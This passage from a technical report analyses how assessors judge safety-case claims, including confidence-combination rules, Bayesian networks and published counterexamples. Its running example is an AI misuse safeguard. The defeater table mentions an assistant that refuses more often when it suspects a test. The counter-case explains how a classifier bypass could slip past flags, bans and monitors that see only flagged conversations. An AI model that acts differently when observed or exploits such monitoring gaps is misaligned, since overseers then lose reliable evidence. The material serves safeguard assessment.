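A developer that can't eliminate a defeater can fix the system or narrow the claim. Goodenough and colleagues give the example of a system that sometimes fails in the cold, whose makers can tell customers not to use it below freezing. Narrowing the claim works less well for a safeguard. If a classifier fails on requests in a rare language, the developer can exclude that language from the claim, but attackers will still use it.

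A developer has a better chance of defending a claim about recovery, such as that it will find and repair any bypass before a novice can finish a dangerous project with it. The argument already allows for new bypasses, so the important doubts are about how quickly the developer would notice one and how quickly novices could work. The argument fails for attackers who need only a few answers and for bypasses that the monitors can't detect.

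Frequent updates cause a different problem, because each one reopens the doubt that the test results describe another version. The claim in the running example covers "the current version" over six months. If the developer fixes a bypass in the second month, the claim no longer covers the system in use. The claim should instead cover every version released in those six months, supported by evidence that the developer tests each update before release and withdraws it if it fails.

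*Confidence in dynamic assurance cases*, a graduate thesis, presents a language in which an assessor's belief in a claim can depend on which evidence is available and on current performance measurements. For example, an assessor could specify that confidence in a classifier drops if the latest version hasn't been red-teamed. This would keep a case up to date, but only with changes that the developer measures.

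A safeguard might therefore meet the standard for a short period, against a stated attacker and with a tested recovery plan, but an open-ended claim about a classifier alone almost certainly can't. Bloomfield and Rushby still treat indefeasibility as a primary criterion in their later work on calculating confidence, but reviewers can disagree about which doubts are credible.

### The running example's defeaters

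A reviewer could raise these doubts, among others, about the claim that the safeguards cut the number of novices who get sustained help to under a tenth:

| Defeater | Kind | How to investigate it |
|---|---|---|
| The red team's bypass still works | rebutting | The developer has already fixed it |
| Many novices can find or buy another bypass | rebutting | Have a new red team attack the repaired system |
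| Many novices get help by splitting a project into harmless-looking questions | rebutting | Test whole projects and have experts grade the help |
| Somebody publishes a bypass in the next six months, and many novices use it | rebutting | Rehearse finding and repairing one |
| The graders missed attacks that succeeded | undermining | Have experts regrade a sample |
| The 3,000 attacks came before the fix | undermining | Check the dates and repeat the tests if necessary |
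| The test attacks were unlike those of real novices | undercutting | Compare them with attempts seen in real use |
| The model would have refused the attacks by itself | undercutting | Send the same attacks with the classifier off |
| The assistant refuses more often when it suspects a test | undercutting | Make the tests look more like real use |
| The bans depend on the classifier's flags | undercutting | See whether testers who use a known bypass lose their accounts |
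| The monitors see only conversations the classifier flagged | undercutting | Review a random sample of the others |

The doubt about the monitors is undercutting because the evidence could be true and still not support the claim. The monitors confirmed no cases of misuse in four months, but if the doubt is correct, that doesn't show that none occurred.

The developer has eliminated one of these 11 defeaters, so its score is 1/11. Without hiring another red team, it could regrade a sample, repeat the tests, switch off the classifier, check the bans and review some unflagged conversations. If all five checks went well, the score would rise to 6/11, even though nobody had looked for a new bypass.

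### Which doubt to investigate first

Barrett and colleagues propose an order for this work. The developer starts with defeaters that threaten the logical soundness of the argument, such as those that attack a reasoning step. Next come those that would require the widest changes to the system or the argument, because such changes can make earlier work useless. The developer ranks the rest by a score:

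(w₁ × likelihood + w₂ × impact) / (w₃ × effort).

Likelihood is the chance that an investigation would sustain the defeater. Impact is how much confidence in the top claim would rise if the investigation refuted the defeater. Effort is the work needed to investigate the defeater, on a scale from 0 to 1. The developer chooses the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃.

For example, a developer might claim that it could detect a new kind of cyberattack and take its AI system offline within seven days. One doubt is that attacks can go unnoticed for weeks. With all weights set to 1, this doubt scores 1.38, based on a likelihood of 0.75, an impact of 0.08 and an effort of 0.6. Another doubt is that managers under pressure would ignore the shutdown procedure. It scores 0.85, based on a likelihood of 0.65, an impact of 0.03 and an effort of 0.8, so the developer should investigate the doubt about unnoticed attacks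 first.

Impact hardly matters in this calculation, because leaving it out would change the scores only to 1.25 and 0.81. Barrett and colleagues recognise that the weights can strongly affect the result and advise teams to try several. But the weight on effort can't change the order of the scores, because it divides them all by the same number.

Adding likelihood to impact can also rank a nearly harmless doubt above a more serious one, and different weights may only partly fix this. Suppose two doubts take equal effort to investigate. One has a likelihood of 0.9 and an impact of 0.01, and the other has a likelihood of 0.1 and an impact of 0.5. Adding the scores with equal weights puts the first doubt ahead, but multiplying them would put the second ahead.

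Likelihood estimates may not help much either. Barrett and colleagues had 50 copies of the language model GPT-4o-mini act as experts and estimate the likelihoods of eight defeaters in a cyber safety case. Seven of the estimates were between 62% and 73%, too close together to rank the defeaters well. The method also assumes that defeaters are independent, although one investigation often settles several of them.

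In the running example, the developer would start with the undercutting defeaters, several of which are easy to check. It also has good reason to bring in the new red team early, because if the team finds another bypass, the developer will have to change the classifier and repeat many of the other checks.

### Counter-cases

A reviewer can also build a counter-case, a structured argument that the system is unsafe. In Assurance 2.0, an exact defeater states the direct opposite of a claim, so the claim is false if the argument for the defeater succeeds. An ordinary, exploratory defeater that succeeds only leaves the claim unsupported.

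Developers can use the same structure to argue for safety. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (2024) explains that eliminative argumentation can take the form of a negative argument, in which the developer starts from "the system is unsafe" and tries to refute it by refuting every reason why the top claim could be false. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a successful use of eliminative argumentation for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. A reviewer's failure to prove a system unsafe does not refute the claim that it is unsafe. Refuting that claim would take an argument covering all the ways the system could be unsafe, so doubts that nobody thought of are a problem here too.

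A counter-case can show how separate doubts fit together. In the running example, a reviewer could argue as follows:

- A reliable bypass existed, and 3,000 test attacks failed to reveal it.
- Somebody who uses such a bypass raises no flag, so the bans don't apply.
- The monitors see only flagged conversations, so they would also miss this person.
- Four months without confirmed misuse is therefore what one would expect even if novices were getting help.

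The reviewer would have to confirm the second and third points and has no evidence that any bypass works on the repaired system, so the counter-case doesn't prove the developer's claim false. But if those points hold, the claim is unsupported until the developer answers the counter-case. A new red team could answer it by failing to find a bypass, or the monitors could answer it by reviewing enough unflagged conversations.

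## Calculating confidence in a whole argument

An assessor who has dealt with the defeaters in a safety case is still uncertain about some of its claims. The decision depends on the top claim, but the assessor's estimates are mostly about claims further down. To get a confidence figure for the top claim, the assessor starts with the claims that rest directly on evidence and works upwards, calculating confidence in each parent claim from confidence in its subclaims.

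In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby calculate confidence last, and only after reviewers have judged the argument logically sound. At the bottom of the argument tree they use the posterior probability of the claim given the evidence, P(C|E), because they have already used the likelihood ratio to decide which evidence belongs in the case.

### The product rule and the sum of doubts

Let a parent claim C rest on subclaims S₁ to Sₙ and a sideclaim W, and let C follow if all of these are true. Confidence in C is then at least the probability that they are all true:

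P(C) ≥ P(W and S₁ and … and Sₙ).

It may be higher, because C could be true for a reason that the argument doesn't mention. If the sideclaim and subclaims are independent, the right-hand side is a simple product:

P(W) × P(S₁) × … × P(Sₙ).

This is the product rule. The sum of doubts is more cautious and doesn't assume independence. Doubt in a claim is 1 minus confidence in it. The argument fails only if at least one of its parts is false, and the chance of that is never more than the sum of the separate chances:

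doubt in C ≤ doubt in W + doubt in S₁ + … + doubt in Sₙ.

If the doubts add up to more than 1, the sum-of-doubts rule gives a confidence of 0. For two parts at 90% each, the product rule gives 81% and the sum-of-doubts rule gives 80%. If the two parts are always true or false together, the correct figure is 90%. The sum-of-doubts rule is exact only if no two parts can be false at once. Independent doubts sometimes coincide, so Barrett and colleagues are mistaken when they write that the rule is exact for them.

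The rules nearly agree when the doubts are small. For n parts that each have doubt d, the product is (1 − d)ⁿ, which is 1 − nd plus terms that are tiny when d is small, and the sum of doubts gives 1 − nd. With seven parts:

| Confidence in each of seven parts | Product rule | Sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 99% | 93% | 93% |
| 95% | 70% | 65% |
| 90% | 48% | 30% |
| 80% | 21% | 0% |

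### A trial on a cyber-misuse case

Barrett and colleagues tried both rules on part of a hypothetical safety case for cyber misuse. The parent claim is the one discussed earlier, that the developer could detect a new kind of cyberattack and take its AI system offline within seven days. Three subclaims support it:

- Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day.
- The developer updates the safety case within five days of detecting the attack.
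- The developer takes the system offline within one day of the top claim becoming false.

There is also a sideclaim that these activities follow one another without delay. Each subclaim has its own evidence and its own sideclaim, for example that a rehearsal of the shutdown was realistic. The assessor must therefore supply seven figures, two for each subclaim and one for the sideclaim about delay.

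For illustration, Barrett and colleagues assumed that the evidence justified 60%, 90% and 80% confidence in the three subclaims. Multiplying by confidence in the sideclaims reduced these figures to 48%, 81% and 56%. The product rule then gave about 20% for the seven-day claim, and the sum of doubts gave 0%.

They also calculated how much confidence each component would need for the seven-day claim to reach 95%. If all seven components have the same confidence p, the product rule gives p⁷ = 0.95 and the sum of doubts gives 7p − 6 = 0.95. In both cases, p is about 99.3%. Total doubt can be at most 5%, which leaves about 0.7% for each component.

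Barrett and colleagues think such confidence would be extremely difficult to reach, given how much depends on people and organisations and how poorly anyone understands frontier AI. The seven components are also only a fragment of a safety case. With 100 components, each would need about 99.95% confidence. But they caution that their result assumes the components are independent and the argument needs all of them. Several different lines of evidence for the same claim might give higher confidence.

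### Why Bloomfield and Rushby changed their method

Bloomfield and Rushby had proposed both rules, and they already warned in their 2022 report that the results shrink quickly. If a parent claim has three subclaims and a sideclaim, each at 99%, the product rule gives it 96%. If all four of those claims rest on similar steps, the parent's figure falls to 85%. It is about half with three levels of such steps and less than a tenth with four.

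Under both rules, the result also depends only on the figures at the bottom of the tree, not on the argument's structure. Adding any claim that isn't certain lowers the result, so a thorough case tends to score worse than a careless one. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors correct for this by adjusting the figures by hand where a step is especially well justified. Barrett and colleagues object that these adjustments are subjective and make assessments harder to reproduce or compare.

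In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending either rule for general use. They had concluded that a claim can have several subclaims for quite different reasons. Every subclaim has to be true for the argument to be sound, whatever the reason, but the reason does affect how confident an assessor should be. For example, two unrelated studies that support the same claim should make an assessor more confident than either study alone, but both rules make the assessor less confident. They still suggest the rules as a supplementary check, since a low result can point to a weak subclaim or to a step with too many subclaims.

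### Adding up the concerns that subclaims remove

The new method starts from concerns. A concern is a scenario, consistent with what the assessor knows, in which the parent claim is false. Each subclaim removes some concerns, and confidence in the subclaim is the share of the total that it removes, with likelier scenarios counting for more. Confidence in the parent is the share that the subclaims remove between them. For two subclaims A and B,

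c(parent) = c(A) + c(B) − c(A and B).

The last term is the share that A and B both remove, which would otherwise be counted twice. The right rule for combining them depends on how large this overlap is.

Bloomfield and Rushby's example of diverse subclaims is about whether a program is free of unreachable code, which is code that should never run but that a fault might activate. Engineers look for it by testing the program and by static analysis, which examines the code without running it. If the two methods are independent, and static analysis removes 90% of all concerns, it also removes 90% of those that testing removes. The overlap is then c(A) × c(B), and the formula simplifies to

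doubt(parent) = doubt(A) × doubt(B).

If testing gives 95% confidence and static analysis gives 90%, the doubts are 5% and 10%. Their product is 0.5%, so confidence in the parent claim is 99.5%.

This is the same arithmetic as multiplying the miss rates of two safeguard layers, and it fails in the same way if the two subclaims share a weakness. Two subclaims at 49% each give 74% if they are independent. The correct figure could be as low as 49% if they remove exactly the same concerns, or as high as 98% if they remove entirely different ones. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that assuming independence can cause larger errors when confidence in the subclaims is low. That is true in percentage points, but when confidence is high, the estimate of the remaining doubt can still be wrong by a large factor. If static analysis removes only concerns that testing also removes, the remaining doubt about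 unreachable code is 5%, ten times what the rule gives.

Multiplying doubts can also count the assessor's initial belief twice. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident in a claim and then receives two irrelevant reports. Confidence given either report is still 90%, but multiplying the two 10% doubts gives a 1% doubt, or 99% confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby would exclude irrelevant evidence before calculating, but a smaller error remains when the evidence has some weight. In the running example, using the probabilities given earlier, an assessor who starts at 50% would reach about 61% from the clean tests alone and 88% from a new red team's failure to find anything alone. Multiplying the doubts gives a combined confidence of 95%, while multiplying the likelihood ratios gives 92% because it counts the initial 50% only once.

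If A removes every concern that B removes, B is contained in A and adds nothing. The overlap of two subclaims can never exceed the smaller of them, so in general

c(parent) ≥ the larger of c(A) and c(B).

Bloomfield and Rushby see little reason to build an argument with contained subclaims, but the formula gives a cautious figure when nobody can show that two lines of evidence are independent.

An argument can also divide the concerns into parts that don't overlap, such as separate hazards or operating conditions, and have a subclaim for each part. These are partitioned subclaims. If part i contains a share wᵢ of the total concern, and cᵢ is confidence in the subclaim within its own part, then

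c(parent) = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ.

Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with two hazards. The first accounts for 60% of the risk, the second for 30%, and everything else, including both hazards at once, for 10%. Confidence of 90%, 95% and 80% in the three respective subclaims gives 90.5% confidence in the parent claim.

The weights are less stable for a safeguard, because attackers choose where to attack. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that a classifier handles plainly worded requests and 50% confident that it handles projects split into harmless-looking questions. If plainly worded requests account for 80% of the concern, the weighted figure is 86%. If attackers learn that splitting works better and the weights reverse, the figure drops to 59%, even though the classifier and the evidence are the same.

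Cumulative subclaims build on one another, and the parent needs all of them. The calculation follows the chain rule of probability:

c(parent) = P(S₁) × P(S₂|S₁) × P(S₃|S₁ and S₂).

The probability that every subclaim in an argument is true can be calculated by multiplying the confidence in each one, given that the earlier ones are true. This equals the product of the separate confidences only if the truth of one subclaim doesn't affect confidence in the next. Bloomfield and Rushby consider three subclaims that deserve 90%, 85% and 80% confidence when assessed separately, which multiply to 61%. If the second deserves 89% given that the first is true, and the third deserves 95% given that both are, the result is 76%.

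### The role of the sideclaim

Under all these rules, the assessor multiplies the combined figure by confidence in the sideclaim. The parent follows only if the subclaims and the sideclaim both hold, and

P(subclaims and sideclaim) = P(subclaims|sideclaim) × P(sideclaim).

Bloomfield and Rushby expect that the truth of the sideclaim will usually not affect confidence in the subclaims, so an assessor can estimate the two separately and multiply them. An assessor who doubts the inference itself can also multiply by a further factor. For example, 80% confidence in a single subclaim, 90% in the sideclaim and a factor of 95% for the inference give 68.4% confidence in the parent claim.

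For diverse subclaims, the sideclaim must establish that they are diverse and independent enough, and for partitioned subclaims, that the parts don't overlap and leave nothing out. With 99% confidence in the partition condition, the figure for the two hazards falls from 90.5% to 89.6%.

In the unreachable code example, 90% confidence in the sideclaim reduces the combined figure from 99.5% to about 89.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that diversity adds little when the sideclaim is weak. But if the figures are taken literally, adding the second line of evidence lowered confidence, because testing alone gave 95%.

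This happens because multiplication leaves no confidence at all if the sideclaim is false. That is appropriate if a false sideclaim would make all the evidence worthless, for example because engineers examined the wrong version of the program. It is too harsh if the only problem is that testing and static analysis share a blind spot, since testing would still justify 95%. The assessor could then average the two possibilities:

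0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95% ≈ 99%.

An assessor should therefore ask what support would remain if the sideclaim were false.

### Choosing the rule for the seven-day claim

Bloomfield and Rushby returned to Barrett and colleagues' three subclaims to see which rule fits them. Leaving out the sideclaim about delay, the rules give very different results for 48%, 81% and 56%:

| Rule | How the subclaims support the parent | Calculation | Result |
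|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | It needs all of them, and their dependence is unknown | 1 − (0.52 + 0.19 + 0.44), raised to 0 | 0% |
| Product | It needs all of them, and they are independent | 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 | 22% |
| Cumulative | It needs all of them, and each builds on the last | the same product, if the figures are conditional | 22% |
| Partitioned | Each covers a separate third of the concerns | the average of the three | 62% |
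| Containment | The strongest removes every concern that the others remove | the largest of the three | 81% |
| Diversity | Each removes concerns independently | 1 − 0.52 × 0.19 × 0.44 | 96% |

The cumulative rule is the right one. Nobody can update the safety case in response to an attack that monitoring has missed, and the ability to shut down promptly is no use if the developer never realises that a shutdown is necessary. The subclaims are also worded so that the five days for updating the case run from detection, and the last day runs from the point when the top claim becomes false. The 81% and 56% are therefore already conditional on the earlier stages having worked. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the product, 21.8%, is exact here.

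It gives the exact chance that all three stages meet their deadlines, but the parent claim could still be true if one of them doesn't. If detection took two days and the update took four, the developer could still finish within seven. Barrett and colleagues mention this possibility, which would make 22% an underestimate. But including the sideclaim about delay lowers the figure to Barrett and colleagues' 20%.

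If the 81% and 56% were not conditional, the chance that all three stages succeed would depend on how the stages were related, and could be anything from 0 to 48%. As Barrett and colleagues note, the same team and budget might support all the stages, so they might tend to succeed or fail together. But the chance that all three succeed couldn't be more than 48%, because that is the chance that detection succeeds. The results of 62%, 81% and 96% are therefore impossible for a chain of this kind, however its stages are related.

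Choosing the wrong rule could change the decision. Nešić et al. (2021) describe a common approach in which a claim counts as true once the calculated belief in it exceeds a preset threshold. With a 95% threshold, an assessor who mistook the three stages for diverse lines of evidence would accept the seven-day claim, even though the correct calculation leaves about 78% doubt.

The opposite mistake is to multiply the confidences of diverse evidence, as if the claim needed every piece. Testing at 95% and static analysis at 90% would then combine to 85.5%, and a developer could raise the score to 95% by deleting the static analysis. An assessor can usually avoid both mistakes by imagining that one subclaim is false. If the parent claim then loses all its support, the subclaims are cumulative. If it loses support for only one hazard or group of users, they are partitioned. If another line of evidence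 still supports all of it, they are diverse or contained. If the answer is unclear, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest trying several rules and investigating further if the difference matters.

### A calculation for the running example

Suppose that the developer in the running example widens its claim to every version released over the six months, and that a new red team has attacked the repaired system and found nothing. The developer could build the argument as follows, with invented figures after the first:

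- The repaired system meets the claim now (92%, from the clean tests and the new red team).
- If it does, later updates will not weaken it (90%).
- If both are true, the developer will repair any published bypass before many novices use it (80%).

The three subclaims are cumulative, so confidence in the top claim is 0.92 × 0.90 × 0.80, or about 66%. An assessor who used the diversity rule by mistake would get 99.8%. The choice of rule affects the result far more here than a change of a few percentage points in any input.

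The calculation can also show where more work would help most. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend it for this and for comparing arguments. Removing all doubt about the present system would raise the result only to 72%. Improving the recovery plan enough to justify 90% confidence in it would raise the result to 75%, so another month of rehearsals might help more than another red team.

The result can feed into an estimate of risk as well. Bloomfield and Rushby give the formula

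R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂,

where P is confidence in the argument, R₁ is the risk if the argument is right, and R₂ is the risk without it. Suppose that the chance of a successful attack in the six months is 1 in 1,000 if the claim is true and 1 in 100 if it is false. With P at 66%, the overall chance is about 1 in 250, and more than four-fifths of it comes from the possibility that the claim is false. Bishop and colleagues' worst-case bound is the same formula with R₂ set to 1.

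### What Bayesian networks add

The combination rules handle only a few patterns of dependence. Bayesian belief networks, introduced earlier with the software-testing model, can represent others, including a single cause that affects several lines of evidence. The assessor draws an arrow wherever one uncertain quantity depends on another, and software updates all the probabilities as evidence arrives.

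To build a network, the assessor first decides where the arrows go. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that no program can do this from the assurance argument alone, because the argument doesn't show how its subclaims depend on each other. The assessor then supplies a probability for each quantity with no arrows leading to it, and a table of probabilities for each of the rest. A quantity with two possible values that depends on five others of the same kind needs 32 probabilities. Few of these probabilities will come from data. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore use the simpler rules by default and keep networks for steps with complicated dependencies, which often become obvious once someone draws the diagram.

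A small network for the running example shows the benefit. Suppose that several red teams attack the repaired system and that the same automatic graders judge all their attempts. The assessor starts with 50% confidence in the claim that the system is adequate. With working graders, each team has a 70% chance of reporting no bypass if the claim is true and a 10% chance if it is false. There is also a 10% chance that the graders are faulty and never report a success. The probability that n teams all report nothing is then

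0.9 × 0.7ⁿ + 0.1 if the claim is true, and

0.9 × 0.1ⁿ + 0.1 if it is false.

| Teams that report no bypass | Confidence if the assessor treats the reports as independent | Confidence from the network | Chance that the graders are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 79% | 22% |
| 2 | 94% | 83% | 31% |
| 3 | 98% | 80% | 39% |
| 4 | 99.5% | 76% | 48% |

A second clean report adds much less confidence than it appears to, and a third lowers it. Even if the system is adequate and the graders work, there is a 66% chance that at least one of three teams will find a bypass. A long run of clean reports therefore makes it more likely that the graders are faulty. After two clean reports, the developer would do better to check the graders than to hire a third team. Confirming that the graders work would raise confidence from 83% to 98%.

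### When more good evidence lowers confidence

In engineering, a multi-legged argument is one with several separate lines of support for the same claim. A British defence standard suggested basing one leg on proof and another on statistical testing. Engineers hope that one leg will compensate for weaknesses in the other, as a backup component does in a machine. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) uses a Bayesian network to find out when that hope is justified.

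The claim in this model is that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. In the testing leg, the system passes thousands of tests without a recorded failure. In the verification leg, engineers prove that the system meets its specification. If the test oracle is wrong, it never detects a failure, and if the specification is wrong, any system passes verification against it. These two flaws can be related, as in the software-testing model. The network has only six quantities, but even the simplest case, in which both legs succeed, requires 12 numbers.

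A second leg often helps. With one set of numbers, each leg alone leaves 12% doubt and the two together leave 4.5%. Multiplying the doubts, as the diversity rule does, would have given 1.4% and overstated the benefit. With another set, verification alone leaves 12%, testing alone leaves 7.4%, and both together leave 6.2%, which is hardly better than testing alone. The benefit generally shrank as mistakes in the specification and the oracle became more likely to occur together.

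Littlewood and Wright also found cases in which good results reduced confidence. In one, 17,921 tests without a failure lowered confidence in the claim from 99.6% to 66.8%. As in the example of the graders, the long run without failures made a faulty oracle much more plausible, which in turn made it more likely that the specification was wrong too.

In another case, both legs raised confidence when used alone, but adding verification to testing lowered it:

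| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Successful verification | 96.6% |
| 10,006 clean tests | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

Adding the successful verification to the clean tests multiplied the doubt by nearly 90. The assessor is almost sure that the specification is correct, but gives the system only about a 1% chance of being perfect. An imperfect system would almost never pass verification against a correct specification, while any system would pass against a wrong one. A pass therefore raises the chance that the specification is wrong from 0.04% to 3.7%. In this model a wrong specification usually comes with a wrong oracle, so the clean tests also become much weaker evidence.

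Littlewood and Wright doubt that real experts would hold all the beliefs in this example, particularly the near-certainty about the specification. They don't take a position on how often the problem arises in practice. In their numerical searches, they found no case in which adding testing to a supportive verification leg lowered confidence. They warn that someone who simply enters numbers into a network and reads off the answer could easily miss such effects.

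An assessor can't detect such an effect from the confidence in each leg alone. Littlewood and Wright show that there is no standard way to build a model of a two-legged argument from separate models of its legs, because neither model includes the dependence between the legs. An assessor who knows only that one leg justifies 96.6% confidence and the other 99.96% can't work out how much confidence they justify together.

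If a claim's truth would guarantee good results, getting those results can't lower confidence in the claim. Then P(E|C) is 1, so P(C|E) is P(C) / P(E), which is never less than P(C). This applies to a claim that a system is perfect, because in the model a perfect system always passes its tests. The claim in the running example doesn't guarantee clean results, because it allows some novices to get help, so a red team could find a bypass even if the claim is true. A long run of clean reports is therefore a reason to check the graders before raising confidence in the top claim.

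## Counterexamples to calculated confidence

The rules for combining confidence start from one probability per claim. An assessor might put a claim at 50% because there is strong evidence on both sides or because there is no evidence. To separate these cases, some methods record three quantities for each claim, which add up to 1: belief that it is true, disbelief, and uncertainty, which is whatever the assessor assigns to neither. In 2016, two NASA researchers tested several of these methods and some based on ordinary probability, and found that most could produce absurd results.

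### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Dempster–Shafer theory lets an assessor give weight to a set of possibilities without dividing it among the members. Bloomfield and Rushby explain it with noisy sensors that monitor a signal light. Suppose the readings justify a weight of 0.5 on green, 0.3 on "yellow or green" and 0.2 on "any of the three colours". Belief in a possibility is the total weight on sets that guarantee it, so belief in green is 0.5 and belief in "yellow or green" is 0.8. Plausibility is 1 minus belief in the opposite. No weight is assigned to red, yellow or "red or yellow", so belief in "red or yellow" is 0 and the plausibility of green is 1.

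A claim in a safety case is either true or false, which leaves only three weights. With belief (b) at 0.7, disbelief (d) at 0.1 and uncertainty (u) at 0.2, the probability of the claim could be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9. Dempster's rule combines two independent sources:

b = (b₁b₂ + b₁u₂ + u₁b₂) / (1 − b₁d₂ − d₁b₂).

The denominator removes the combinations where one source supports the claim and the other opposes it, and rescales the rest. If a second source gives 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the combined belief is 0.815.

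Audun Jøsang's subjective logic uses the same three quantities, which together make up an "opinion", and adds a base rate, the probability that the assessor would give the claim without any evidence. An assessor can derive an opinion from r observations in favour and s against:

b = r / (r + s + W), d = s / (r + s + W), u = W / (r + s + W).

W is usually 2, and a higher value makes uncertainty fall more slowly. The expected probability is belief plus the base rate times uncertainty. With a base rate of one half:

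| Observations | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 8 for, 2 against | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 75% |
| 800 for, 200 against | 0.798 | 0.200 | 0.002 | 79.9% |
| 3,000 for, none against | 0.9993 | 0 | 0.0007 | 99.97% |

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) defines first-order confidence as the share committed to belief or disbelief, and second-order confidence as the precision of that commitment. Both grow with the number of observations.

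The last row fits the 3,000 failed attacks in the running example. It is an opinion about whether the system will block the next attack and matches the earlier calculation that treated all miss rates as equally likely. Its low uncertainty reflects only the number of tests and leaves out the doubt about whether real attackers behave like the testers.

To merge opinions from independent sources, an assessor can use cumulative fusion, which amounts to adding up their observations:

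b = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁) / (u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂).

### Twelve techniques

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examined twelve techniques from fifteen papers. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or its relatives, and one used weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway first tried to reproduce each paper's example, then changed it and checked whether the result was still plausible. They kept the original weights and settings where they could, so that nobody could blame an implausible result on misuse.

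Graydon and Holloway found counterexamples for nine of the twelve techniques. They had too little material to test the other three. They could not reproduce a worked example from two of those papers. In the third, they reproduced part of the calculation but could not understand its claims well enough to build a fair variant.

A counterexample shows that a technique's result can be wrong, but not how often. A technique with some absurd results could still do better on average than unaided judgement. Graydon and Holloway accept this possibility, but want evidence from controlled experiments or historical studies. They found only one experiment with students and one survey of experts.

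### One bad hazard among twenty-one

A technique by Ayoub and colleagues uses Dempster's rule when several pieces of evidence support one claim, and a weighted average when a claim covers several hazards. It calls belief "sufficiency". Graydon and Holloway applied it to a system with 21 hazards. Mathematical proofs about the software support the claim that engineers have eliminated twenty of them, with a sufficiency of 0.80 each. Other analysis and tests support the claim about the last hazard at 0.815. With equal weights, as in the original example, overall sufficiency is

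(20 × 0.80 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.801.

Now suppose engineers entered the wrong premises into the proof software for one hazard, so the proof does not show what they intended. The proof's sufficiency drops to 0.05, but the average drops only to 0.765. Ayoub and colleagues state no exact test for accepting an argument, but they reject one whose uncertainty is very high compared with its sufficiency. Uncertainty here is 0.096, so the argument passes.

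| Variant | Hazards | Published sufficiency | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All evidence is good | 21 | 0.801 | 0.801 |
| One proof is worthless | 21 | 0.765 | 0.765 |
| One proof is worthless, and nineteen other hazards count as one | 3 | 0.079 | 0.555 |
| Operating history contradicts the claim about the last hazard | 21 | 0.777 | 0.777 |

In the last row, the hazard has been occurring far more often than the safety case allows. This cuts the sufficiency for that hazard from 0.815 to 0.326 but hardly changes the total. Someone who looked only at the total might decide there was nothing to investigate.

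The third row shows the effect of how finely engineers divide the hazards. The system and its evidence are the same as in the row above, but nineteen of the dangerous states now share one name. Graydon and Holloway report that sufficiency falls to 0.079 and the argument becomes unacceptable. This figure appears to be an error. The three sufficiencies add up to 1.665, and dividing by 21 gives 0.079, but the technique's formula divides by three, which gives 0.555. Uncertainty is then only 0.075, so the argument would still pass. Even so, relabeling the hazards lowers sufficiency from 0.765 to 0.555, which is a large effect for a change of labels.

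Giving the merged hazard nineteen times the weight of each other hazard would restore the 0.765. But the examples that weighted hazards all used equal weights, and the papers gave no other guidance on choosing weights.

### Multiplication, conflict and other failures

Techniques that multiply have the opposite fault, as the product rule does, because small doubts build up into a large one. Graydon and Holloway applied one, by Cyra and Górski, to a case in which an assessor was sure that the system handled four of twenty hazards, had very high confidence about one and had high confidence about the other fifteen. The result was no confidence in the system's safety. The result was the same for an assessor who was sure about nineteen hazards and had evidence that the twentieth was out of control. Plain multiplication shows why this can happen. Twenty hazards at 95% confidence each give 36% overall,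 and so do nineteen at 100% and one at 36%.

A technique based on subjective logic had trouble with conflicting evidence. Its example is an airport X-ray machine that must not give people too much radiation. In the NASA variant, a proof supports the software with a belief of 0.95, and a failed test counts against it with a disbelief of 0.95. Fusing the two gives a belief and a disbelief of 0.49 each. Adding a code inspection that finds nothing wrong, with a belief of only 0.60, raises the combined belief to 0.51 and lowers the disbelief to 0.47. The sensible response would be to find out why the test failed. The cause could be a wrong compiler setting, for example, which neither the proof nor the inspection would detect.

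Belief in this example's top claim stays at about 0.90 throughout, because the technique combines the software and a separate timer with a logical "or", as if either would be enough. If the machine needed both, belief would be about 0.40. The choice between "and" and "or" therefore affects belief much more than the inspection does.

Some counterexamples were particular to one technique:

- A questionnaire asks whether different people wrote and checked a list of hazards, and whether there is information about their competence. Two engineers known to be incompetent can score very high, because a record of incompetence is information about competence.
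- A Bayesian network describes how often a system fails separately from how severe its failures are. It rates a system whose severe failures are rare the same as one whose severe failures are common, although the second is about a million times as risky.
- Another network, by Zhao and colleagues, calculates confidence that a system is safe from evidence that two hazards are gone. Confidence that the hazard list is complete hardly affects the result, which is 89.996% when that confidence is 99.9% and still 86.404% when it is 0.1%.

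The published results for the last network fit a simple formula, in which c is confidence that the list is complete:

86.4% + 3.6% × c.

Someone certain that the list left hazards out would still be 86.4% confident in the system. No finding about the hazard analysis could move the result by more than 3.6 percentage points.

### Missing data, heavy work and no decision rule

Graydon and Holloway also object that nobody has a trustworthy source for the numbers these techniques need. Surveys record how often some industrial components fail, but there are generally no comparable data on how much confidence a safety technique deserves. Many of the papers rely on expert judgement instead, and none offers substantial evidence that the experts' figures are good enough.

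Calculating confidence also takes a lot of work. For every step of an argument, the network by Zhao and colleagues needs twelve nodes, nine probabilities and a table of conditional probabilities. The questionnaire technique attaches a separate argument with at least 51 elements to every piece of evidence. A full safety case may have thousands of steps and pieces of evidence.

Few of the papers explain how to use the confidence figure a technique produces. If the figure is 80%, a regulator doesn't know whether this is too little to put the system into service, barely enough or plenty. Other researchers can't judge the technique either, because they don't know which decision the figure should lead to.

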